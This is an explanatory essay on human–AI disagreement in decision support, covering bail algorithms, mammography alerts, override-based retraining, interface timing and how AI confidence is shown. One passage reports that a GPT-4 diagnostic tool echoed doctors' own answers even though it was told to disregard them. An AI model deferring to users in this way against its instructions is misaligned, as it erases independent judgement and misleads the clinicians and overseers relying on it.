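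*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that a different algorithm would have done worse than the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the algorithm's recommendation, either cash bail or release without a deposit, at randomly chosen hearings. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. On its own, the algorithm would have required bail more often than the judge did from people who would have stayed out of trouble without bail.

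Showing the judge the advice at randomly selected hearings lets researchers estimate its effect despite the missing outcomes. Suppose the judge sees the advice at 1,000 hearings and not at another 1,000. About the same number of defendants in each group would behave well if released, and researchers don't need to know that number. If the judge releases 700 of these defendants with the advice and 680 without it, about 20 fewer people faced unnecessary bail because of the advice. The algorithm never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could only put upper and lower limits on how it would have compared with the judge.

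The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the algorithm's recommendations without adjusting them. Their figures imply that, at hearings where the judge did not see the advice, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36.5% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25.2%. Some of the algorithm's extra errors may therefore reflect a low threshold for recommending cash bail rather than bad predictions.

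### Four ways to find the right answer

| Method | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudication | A verdict on each case | Experts can be wrong, and may know how the case ended |
| Shadow mode | A human decision that the AI did not influence | The decision still controls which outcomes appear |
| Random assignment | A fair comparison between groups of cases | It gives averages and needs many cases |
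| Later outcomes | Evidence that does not rest on opinion | Luck, missing data and the effects of treatment |

Adjudication is the only one of the four that directly judges a single decision, and researchers have used it on AI alerts in Nairobi clinics. According to FDA guidance, when two tests disagree and the method used to decide between them is not definitive, the results provide "little or no useable information" about the new test's performance. Few treatment decisions could be settled by a definitive method, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other treatment.

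*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a more practical approach to predicting neurological recovery. Treatment decisions determined which patients' recovery could be observed. The paper scores its models in the usual way for patients whose outcomes were certain. For the rest, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened, and it keeps the two groups separate. A hospital that reviews disagreements should also keep these groups separate, so that nobody mistakes an expert's guess for a known outcome.

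Adjudicators are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened. In the pneumonia case, a reviewer who knows that the woman came back on day 3 will probably find the decision to send her home harder to defend. In *Assessing patient safety in a pediatric telemedicine setting*, two physicians rated online doctors' diagnoses using only the information those doctors had at the time, ignoring later laboratory results. A disagreement record saves the inputs, so its reviewers can do the same. The hospital could also hide which answer came from the AI, in case a reviewer favours one side.

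Shadow mode gives the independent human decisions that the accuracy formula needs, but it overstates how much people will disagree with the AI in normal use. In Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation at 30.1% of hearings when the recommendation was hidden and at 24.5% when it was shown. This fall does not mean that the judge learned something from the recommendations. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail cases in which only some judges' decisions came with a recommendation. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed it is blamed less if things go wrong.

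Random assignment is the best way to deal with selective outcomes, but it can't show who was right about a particular defendant. Retailers have run experiments on overrides. This would be harder for a hospital, which would have to withhold potentially useful warnings from some patients' doctors.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision. The AI in the pneumonia case estimated a 14% risk of serious decline. If that was correct, 86 of every 100 such patients would not seriously decline, so one patient's outcome could not show whether the AI was right. Testing the estimate would take hundreds of similar cases, and even then, treatment may have prevented some of the declines.

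Singh and colleagues raise a related problem with comparing patients whose doctors followed the AI with patients whose doctors did not. A patient hospitalized after an override might have been hospitalized anyway, and doctors may override more often for sicker patients. Singh and colleagues therefore want statistical adjustment for such differences, but adjustment can't fully correct for anything the record leaves out. The record may also miss what happens to patients who change insurers or get treated elsewhere. Hospital stays and deaths usually appear in the data, but a slow decline at home often does not.

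### Why an override is a poor training label

People override or follow advice for reasons unrelated to its quality, so retraining the AI to copy their overrides would be a poor substitute for all this, though much less work. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. An algorithm trained on those decisions would partly learn how an approaching election affects judges.

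Singh and colleagues describe a worse failure, suppression bias, in which the AI learns to stop giving advice that is correct but hard to follow. In a larger version of their heart-failure example, 70% of 50 clinicians refer the patient to a specialist because they lack the skill or confidence to start the drug. An AI that treats every override as an equally good opinion rates referral as better and stops recommending the drug, even though the clinicians needed training or support.

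The proposed remedy is to give more weight to skilled clinicians. Each response gets the weight β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is the clinician's estimated skill from 0 to 1, β₀ is everyone's minimum weight, and β₁ sets how much skill counts. In a simplified example, each clinician casts one weighted vote, the 35 who override have a skill of 0.2, the 15 who accept have a skill of 0.9, and β₁ is 1. With a minimum weight of 0.1, the overrides total 10.5 and the acceptances total 15, so the AI keeps recommending the drug. With a minimum weight of 0.5, the totals are 24.5 and 21, so the AI stops recommending it. The remedy therefore works only if somebody chooses the weights well.

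It also depends on a circular measure of skill. The system scores clinicians by how closely their choices match its current estimate of good advice, which it derives from clinicians' choices. Singh and colleagues propose checking the result against patient outcomes, which again raises the difficulties of selective outcomes. They also warn that if the most skilled clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting will strengthen it.

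Seniority would be a poor substitute for measured skill. When the ear specialists in Yi and colleagues' study rejected the AI's answer, professors reached the right diagnosis in 11 of 26 cases and senior trainees in 14 of 30. These numbers are too small to rank the two groups, but nothing in them supports giving more weight to a professor's override.

Retraining on outcomes instead of overrides can also fail if only some outcomes are visible. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, and everyone it accepts succeeds. Each round of retraining uses only the accepted applicants, so the model's confidence in its rule rises to the maximum the set-up allows, even though it gets no outcome data on the applicants it rejected.

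### Which disagreements to review

Experts' time is limited, and sending them the cases where the AI and the person are furthest apart can waste it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) show why in *When Should Humans Step In?*, a study of peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Language models scored 3,408 papers on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, and the researchers asked which aspects a human should also assess to predict a paper's average review score.

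In their simplest model, the value of asking a human about one aspect is β² × V, where V is the variation in human scores that the AI's scores can't predict and β is how strongly that unpredictable part affects the final result. The formula does not include the size of the gap between human and AI.

Suppose humans score three papers 3, 5 and 7 for clarity, and the AI gives them 5, 7 and 9. The gap is always two points, so subtracting two from the AI's score gives the human score, and asking a human adds nothing. Now suppose humans score the same papers 6, 7 and 8 for the quality of their evidence, and the AI gives each of them 7. The average gap is less than one point, but the AI's scores don't show which paper has the best evidence. Asking a human is more useful here, if the quality of evidence affects the final score.

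When each paper could get only two human assessments, choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger, on a ten-point scale, than choosing them with the formula. For comparison, human assessments of all ten aspects left an average error of about 0.48 points with one of the models. The AI's scores plus three well-chosen human assessments did equally well. Those three always covered originality, significance, and whether the evidence supports the claims.

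This test used old reviews, and a language model extracted the "human" scores from the reviewers' text. It also selected aspects within a paper rather than cases within a log, but the reasoning should still apply. If a hospital already knows that its AI overstates the size of every nodule by 2 mm, its experts learn little from reviewing another hundred of those disagreements. They would learn more from smaller, unexplained disagreements that would change the patient's treatment.

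The formula can also miss rare problems. It never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it and human scores for it hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always assess such aspects and also fully review a random sample of cases.

Whoever chooses the cases to review has to record how likely each one was to be picked. Suppose reviewers of the 1,000-case example check half of the disagreements (75) and a fifth of the agreements (170). On average, the AI will be right in 210 of these 245 cases and the person in 185, which makes them look 86% and 76% accurate. Both figures are too low, and the gap is about twice its true size, because disagreements are overrepresented. Counting each reviewed disagreement twice and each reviewed agreement five times gives the correct figures of 90% and 85%.

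## When should the interface reveal that the AI disagrees?

A disagreement record can include a person's independent view only if they record it before the software shows them the AI's advice. Suppose a radiologist is about to read a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, that an AI has rated as suspicious. The software could handle the AI's advice in four ways.

| Sequence | What the radiologist sees | What the software can record | Does the radiologist's own view survive? |
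|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | The image with the AI's mark already on it | The advice and the final reading | No |
| Human judgement first | The image alone, then the AI's result in every case | First reading, advice, final reading | Yes |
| Safety-net alert | The image alone, then an alert only if the radiologist calls it normal | First reading, whether the alert appeared, final reading | Yes, if the software keeps a reading that the radiologist later changes |
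| Independent readings and an arbiter | The image alone; another person settles any disagreement | Both readings and the arbiter's decision | Yes |

### Showing the advice first

Showing the AI's advice first is the simplest sequence to build, and a large randomised trial supports it. Sweden's MASAI trial covered 105,934 women, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. For about half of them, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image, according to Lund University. With the AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between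 screenings, but that difference was not statistically significant.

MASAI could measure these benefits without recording anyone's unaided reading because it compared two groups of women. A hospital that adopts the same setup has no comparison group, and its log can't show whether a reader agreed with the AI or deferred to it.

Radiologists check marks more carefully if they know an AI made them. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. Their final decisions were less accurate after an AI's marks (80.8%) than after a radiologist's (85.0%), mainly because this AI raised more false alarms. But when the marks were equally wrong, they were better at correcting the AI's. Telling them who had made the marks raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.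 An interface that shows advice before the person decides should at least label the advice as coming from an AI.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

Psychologists have long studied advice by asking people a question, showing them advice, and asking them to answer again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this "judge-advisor" method with AI advice and also asks people to rate their confidence before and after seeing it. The change in each person's answer shows how much they relied on the AI.

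Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argued in 2021 that these designs can reduce overreliance on AI. Later experiments with physicians produced conflicting results on whether the timing of the advice matters.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* compared physicians who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis with those who received it together with the patient's information and those who received none. All thought aloud as they worked. Those who diagnosed first were the most accurate and had the best-calibrated confidence, and those without advice did worst. Physicians who diagnosed first also studied the patient's information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

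Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no clear advantage to showing the AI's answer before or after doctors gave their own. In the trial, 70 US doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with help from a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer and 82% afterwards. The gap between 85% and 82% could be chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine points higher.

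Answering first took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. That difference could also be chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. Still, 95% of the doctors who answered first said they would use the tool in their daily work, compared with 96% of the others. All of them had volunteered for a study of AI, so other doctors might be less willing to spend the extra time.

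The trial also exposed a flaw in asking the person first. The doctors pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them, even though its instructions told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them, and 3% of the time if it had answered first. Some disagreements probably disappeared before anyone could record them, which may also be why asking the person first helped less here than in the other experiment. The remedy is to run the AI on the case alone, save its answer, and show that answer only after the doctor has committed to their own.

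Asking people to rate their confidence in their first answer takes little extra effort. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 puzzle answers from 27 people who had initially disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58. If people at one level of confidence switched half the time, those one level higher would switch about 37% of the time. The analysis was small and not planned in advance. Still, a reviewer would want to know whether a doctor who overrode the AI was confident or guessing.

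In an emergency, nobody should have to fill in a form before seeing a warning, but an interface can still record many first answers if it delays the warning briefly. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested recommendations about blood transfusion and brain surgery that appeared while a clock counted down. When the recommendation was wrong, participants gave 70 answers, 55 of which they had entered before it appeared and left unchanged.

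No experiment has yet shown how requiring clinicians to give their own answer first works in combination with explanations when they disagree with an AI. *From Confidence to Checking* (Farahmandazad and Yoo, 2026) proposes such an experiment but has no results.

### The safety net in German breast screening

A safety-net alert prompts a person to look again only when the AI disagrees with their judgement. The largest test is PRAIM, a study within Germany's national screening programme, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists screened 463,094 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either found it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

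The radiologists could use their usual software or a viewer with AI. The viewer labelled more than half the mammograms "normal" before anyone read them. If a radiologist called a mammogram normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert, marked the area, and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist had used the viewer.

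| What happened in the AI group | Mammograms |
|---|---|
| The AI's score was high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| The radiologist called the image normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist changed the reading | 1,077 |
| The woman was recalled for tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists changed their reading after 48% of the alerts they saw, and about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues say these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim is probably too strong, because the other radiologist might have found some of them.

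The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues could not determine how many of those women had cancer, but planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls did not rise, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, a very early stage, and some of these might never have caused harm.

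The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the AI, and they could see the "normal" labels before choosing. Some read the mammograms labelled normal in the AI viewer, then switched for the rest to their usual software, which had better zoom tools and made it easier to share notes at the conference. This put more of the suspicious mammograms in the comparison group and made the AI look less useful than it was.

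Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so most of the reported gain depends on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists read each mammogram and whether the AI had labelled it normal. Their checks support the result, but no adjustment can account for every other reason for choosing one viewer over the other. PRAIM therefore provides weaker evidence that the AI caused the increase than a randomised trial could. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and helped design it and write it up.

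PRAIM also does not show that a safety net works better than advice first, because it used both and never compared them. The "normal" labels appeared before the reading and the alerts after it. A radiologist who opened a mammogram without a label already knew that the AI had not cleared it, so even the first reading was not fully independent.

The alert threshold matters as much as the timing. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested software in Scotland as a safety net that gave its result only after two radiologists had decided not to recall a woman. The result conflicted with 1,345 of 10,889 decisions, and reviewers recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer.

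| | German safety net | Scottish safety net |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mammograms with an alert | 0.9% | 12.4% |
| Alerts per cancer found | 11 | 122 |
| Cancers found through alerts, per 1,000 women | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The comparison is rough, because the programmes used different AI products and the Scottish alerts covered only cases that the full screening process had already cleared. The Scottish reviewers also dealt with 63% of the alerts in 30 seconds or less. In about half the cases they dismissed, earlier mammograms showed that the suspicious area had not notably changed.

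### Sending disagreements to an arbiter

When a person and an AI disagree, a second person can make the decision instead. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, simulated this method, with the first person and the AI judging each case separately. They used more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. In all ten datasets, the method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

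The difference came from how people handled disagreement. When the AI was right and the person had initially disagreed, the person switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people rejected its advice 80% of the time, compared with 47% for tie-breakers, because tie-breakers often made the same mistake as the AI.

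The table applies those rates to 1,000 invented yes-or-no cases in which the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%.

| Before any advice | Cases | Correct after AI advice | Correct after a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Only the AI right | 240 | 82 | 170 |
| Only the person right | 140 | 112 | 66 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **754** | **796** |

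The tie-breaker gains more from accepting good advice than it loses from accepting bad advice, because the AI is right more often than the person. With a less accurate AI, the result could reverse. The method would also need another person for 380 of these 1,000 cases, or 38%. In the ten datasets, that share ranged from 22% to 49%.

Berger and colleagues' tie-breakers did not know that anyone had disagreed. Arbiters in hospitals usually see both opinions, so they also receive AI advice. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with old mammograms from 45,602 British women. The researchers replaced the second of two human readers with an AI and asked pairs of specialists to arbitrate.

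The arbiters correctly rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. They also rejected 93 correct warnings, mostly about cancers that doctors had not originally found until later. Before arbitration, the AI and the human reader together flagged 32.4% of the cancers that came to light between screenings. After arbitration, only 8.8% were still flagged. The arbiters had some reason to doubt the AI, because it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 rejected cancers whose location was known.

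Replacing a reader with the AI raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, although Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40%. Adding an AI without removing a reader only increases the workload. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of doing this for 15,356 women in Germany. Cases referred to the radiologists' conference rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and the extra 861 cases led to ten more cancer diagnoses.

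A hospital could hide the AI's opinion from the arbiter until the arbiter has read the image. That would be closer to the method Berger and colleagues simulated, and it would record a third independent view. The arbiter could then look at the AI's mark before making a final decision.

### How advice can change the evidence people require

Advice can change the kinds of mistakes people make without changing how many they make. Signal detection theory describes this with two measures. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell a real match from a false one, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before they say "match". (Doctors use "sensitivity" differently, for the share of sick patients that a test catches.)

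Suppose two forensic analysts each examine 100 suspects who match the evidence and 100 who don't. The cautious analyst accepts 60 real matches and 23 false ones. The other accepts 77 real matches and 40 false ones. Each makes 137 correct decisions out of 200, and they have the same sensitivity, meaning they are equally good at telling matches from non-matches. But the second analyst has a lower criterion, meaning they accept a match on weaker evidence, and wrongly accuses 17 more people.

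In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a smaller shift of this kind in an online experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a group of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. Others had a "hypothesis-driven" interface, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainties but gave no recommendation. A control group had no AI.

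Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. All the groups with recommendations used a lower criterion than the control group, so they needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion did not differ significantly from the control group's, but its participants took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it, but recommendations shifted their criterion just as much.

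These participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the shift may differ in size, or even direction, among doctors or analysts. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They flagged 59% without AI and 46% with it. With AI, they caught fewer of the cancers (78% instead of 84%) but correctly cleared more of the other women (85% instead of 67%). The AI made these radiologists more cautious about flagging an image and, judging by these figures, better at telling which women had cancer.

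A disagreement log should therefore count false alarms and missed cases separately, because accuracy alone could hide a change in the criterion. A hypothesis-driven interface gives no recommendation, so the log would have no overrides to record. An organisation that wants both the interface and the log could have the AI log a recommendation in shadow mode while people explore the evidence.

### When to interrupt

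Interrupting is worthwhile when the AI is often right in the disagreements it raises, and how often it is right depends on the kind of disagreement. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports who was right when an AI and radiologists in Singapore disagreed.

| Disagreement | AI right, against consultants | AI right, against junior residents |
|---|---|---|
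| The AI flagged an image that the doctor passed | 157 of 236 (67%) | 502 of 683 (73%) |
| The AI passed an image that the doctor flagged | 17 of 83 (20%) | 58 of 155 (37%) |

These figures support alerts about possible missed findings over alerts that a case looks normal. They also suggest that interruptions would help juniors more than they would help consultants. The AI's warnings would be right much less often in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, as the German figure of one cancer per eleven alerts shows.

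Even so, the German alerts look worth the interruption. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms with an alert, against 30 seconds on those where the AI made no confident judgment. If each alert added about a minute, the 2,233 alerts added about 37 hours of reading, or 11 minutes per cancer found. This estimate excludes the conferences and the 337 women who had further tests but did not have cancer.

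The case for not showing a disagreement is that every needless alert makes the next one easier to dismiss, a problem known as alert fatigue. A radiologist will probably take alerts more seriously if they appear on one mammogram in a hundred than if they appear on one in eight. Radiologists who expect the software to catch mistakes may also read mammograms less carefully.

For most work, the best default is for the interface to save the AI's answer without showing it, let the person decide, and interrupt only if the AI disagrees with a decision that could cause serious harm and can still be changed. Milder signals, such as the traffic-light warnings used in Nairobi clinics, could flag less urgent disagreements. Showing the AI's advice first makes more sense where seconds matter, or where a trial like MASAI has shown that it helps, but the organisation should then have people judge a random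 sample of cases without the AI.

Logging disagreements without showing them can help set the alert threshold. In PRAIM's comparison group, the AI scored 3,140 mammograms high enough for an alert, but no alert appeared. Following up cases like these would show how many cancers radiologists find without the alert. A hospital could test a lower threshold the same way before interrupting anyone.

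## How should the AI's uncertainty be shown?

An alert threshold reduces the AI's confidence score to a yes or no, so a radiologist sees the same alert whether the score barely passed the threshold or was far above it. The interface could also show the score, but that helps only if the score is accurate and people understand it.

### When stated confidence can be trusted

An AI advisor is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The table gives invented results for 1,000 recommendations.

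| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 0 points |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 400 | 320 | 80% | 10 points |
| 99% | 100 | 95 | 95% | 4 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the sum of (n/N) × |confidence − accuracy|, where n is the number of answers in each row and N is the total. Here it is (0.2 × 0) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.4 × 10) + (0.1 × 4) = 7.4 percentage points. The measure ignores direction, so an underconfident AI could have the same score as this overconfident one.

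Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help people tell good advice from bad. This AI is right 70.5% of the time overall, so if it attached "70.5%" to every recommendation, its calibration error would be zero, but every recommendation would look equally reliable. The AUC measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC for the table is about 0.67.

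The overall accuracy of 70.5% describes the system as a whole. A court telling jurors how often the AI is wrong would give the corresponding error rate, 29.5%. A doctor deciding about one patient needs the AI's confidence in its recommendation for that patient.

Software can measure consistency by asking a language model the same question ten times and counting the matching answers. If eight runs recommend admission, the consistency is 80%, but the advice may be right more or less often than that, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Consistency is still a useful clue to whether an answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79, across 30 combinations of model and task, for a measure that compares the meanings of repeated answers.

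Asking a language model how sure it is tends to work less well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. An interface that shows a confidence percentage should therefore make clear whether it came from the model's internal probabilities, repeated runs, or the model's own report.

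### Percentages

People respond to signs of confidence less than designers might expect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each, about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Many answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a percentage ("85%" or "30%"), a label or a cautious sentence. On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers 3.62.

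One reason may be that people interpret confidence percentages differently. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work.

The experiment shows how strongly labels influence people, but not whether accurate labels would help. The researchers attached high- and low-confidence labels to both right and wrong answers, and participants rated a screenshot without making a decision. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which examined decisions, found that showing the AI's confidence led people to follow right advice more and wrong advice less, whereas asking them to reflect on their own confidence made little difference.

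Other ways of showing uncertainty have had mixed effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

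### Words

Chatbots mostly express doubt in words, and readers miss much of what the model could convey about its uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues asked 122 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right, using only the model's explanation. The readers' estimates were not much better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.59 to 0.60). The internal probabilities of the three models, all now old, did better (AUC 0.75 to 0.78).

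A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording. Readers' estimates were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". Their estimates were also higher after longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and had a higher AUC, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most readers lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when readers chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that advice is doubtful helps only if the person has a better alternative. Doctors often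 do, so this result may not apply to medicine.

Most models' phrases of doubt are also badly calibrated unless developers give explicit instructions or extra training, according to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) tries to correct this by matching the model's confidence to the numbers people attach to common phrases.

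However, those numbers depend on the event being described. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. For example, a patient might think a "possible" stroke is likelier than a "possible" rash.

### What intelligence agencies learned about words

Intelligence analysts have dealt with this problem for decades. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce the estimate, took the phrase to mean a chance of about 65%. His colleagues had all agreed to the phrase, but when he asked them what chance they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

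US intelligence agencies, which also have rules for recording dissent, now use a standard scale. Intelligence Community Directive 203 gives each phrase a range.

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
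| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, which reflects how solid the basis for that judgement is. An analyst might think an attack likely but have low confidence because the judgement rests on one informant. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

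Most AI displays do not make this distinction, though it would be useful in medicine. In the pneumonia case, the AI estimated a 14% risk of serious decline. That estimate would look the same on screen whether it was based on a full set of tests or on little more than the patient's age, but in the second case one new test result could change it greatly.

A standard scale does little good if readers can't see it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the directive's phrases on 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time when they saw only the phrase, and 66% when the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Showing the ranges only when readers clicked or hovered over the phrase did not substantially help. An AI interface that expresses probabilities in words should print the number beside them every time.

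### Ranges and sets of possible answers

When an AI predicts a quantity, a range works well for showing its uncertainty. Suppose an AI predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for three to nine days, with five as the best guess. A manager who plans for eight days disagrees with the best guess but doesn't contradict the AI, because eight is within the range. If the screen showed only "five days", the same plan would look like an override.

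For a choice between diagnoses, the equivalent is a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, contain the right answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) explains the standard version, which a hospital could apply as follows.

1. The hospital takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows. Each patient's score is one minus the probability that the AI gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means a bad miss.
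2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.85.
3. For each new patient, the set includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the AI gives a probability of at least 15%.

| Diagnosis | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 92% | 48% |
| Heart failure | 5% | 31% |
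| Blood clot in the lung | 2% | 16% |
| Asthma | 1% | 5% |
| **Set shown to the doctor** | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, heart failure, blood clot |

The AI's probabilities don't need to be well calibrated for this to work, but the new patients must resemble the 99 past ones. If the hospital starts to treat a different population, the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee is also easy to misread. The method guarantees only that 95% of all sets will contain the right answer, and the rate can be lower for some kinds of set. Yet *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a 95% set containing diseases B and D as a 95% probability that the patient has one of them.

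*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) gives an example with a 90% target. One model's single-answer sets were right for 83.8% of English questions and 70.8% of Arabic ones, while sets that listed every option always included the right answer. Adjusting the model's probabilities beforehand raised the single-answer figures to 86.7% and 78.1%. A doctor who saw a single diagnosis labelled "90% guaranteed" would therefore trust it too much.

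Sets can also be too long to be useful. After the adjustment, the same model's sets contained an average of 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets reliably included the correct cell class but often added unlikely classes.

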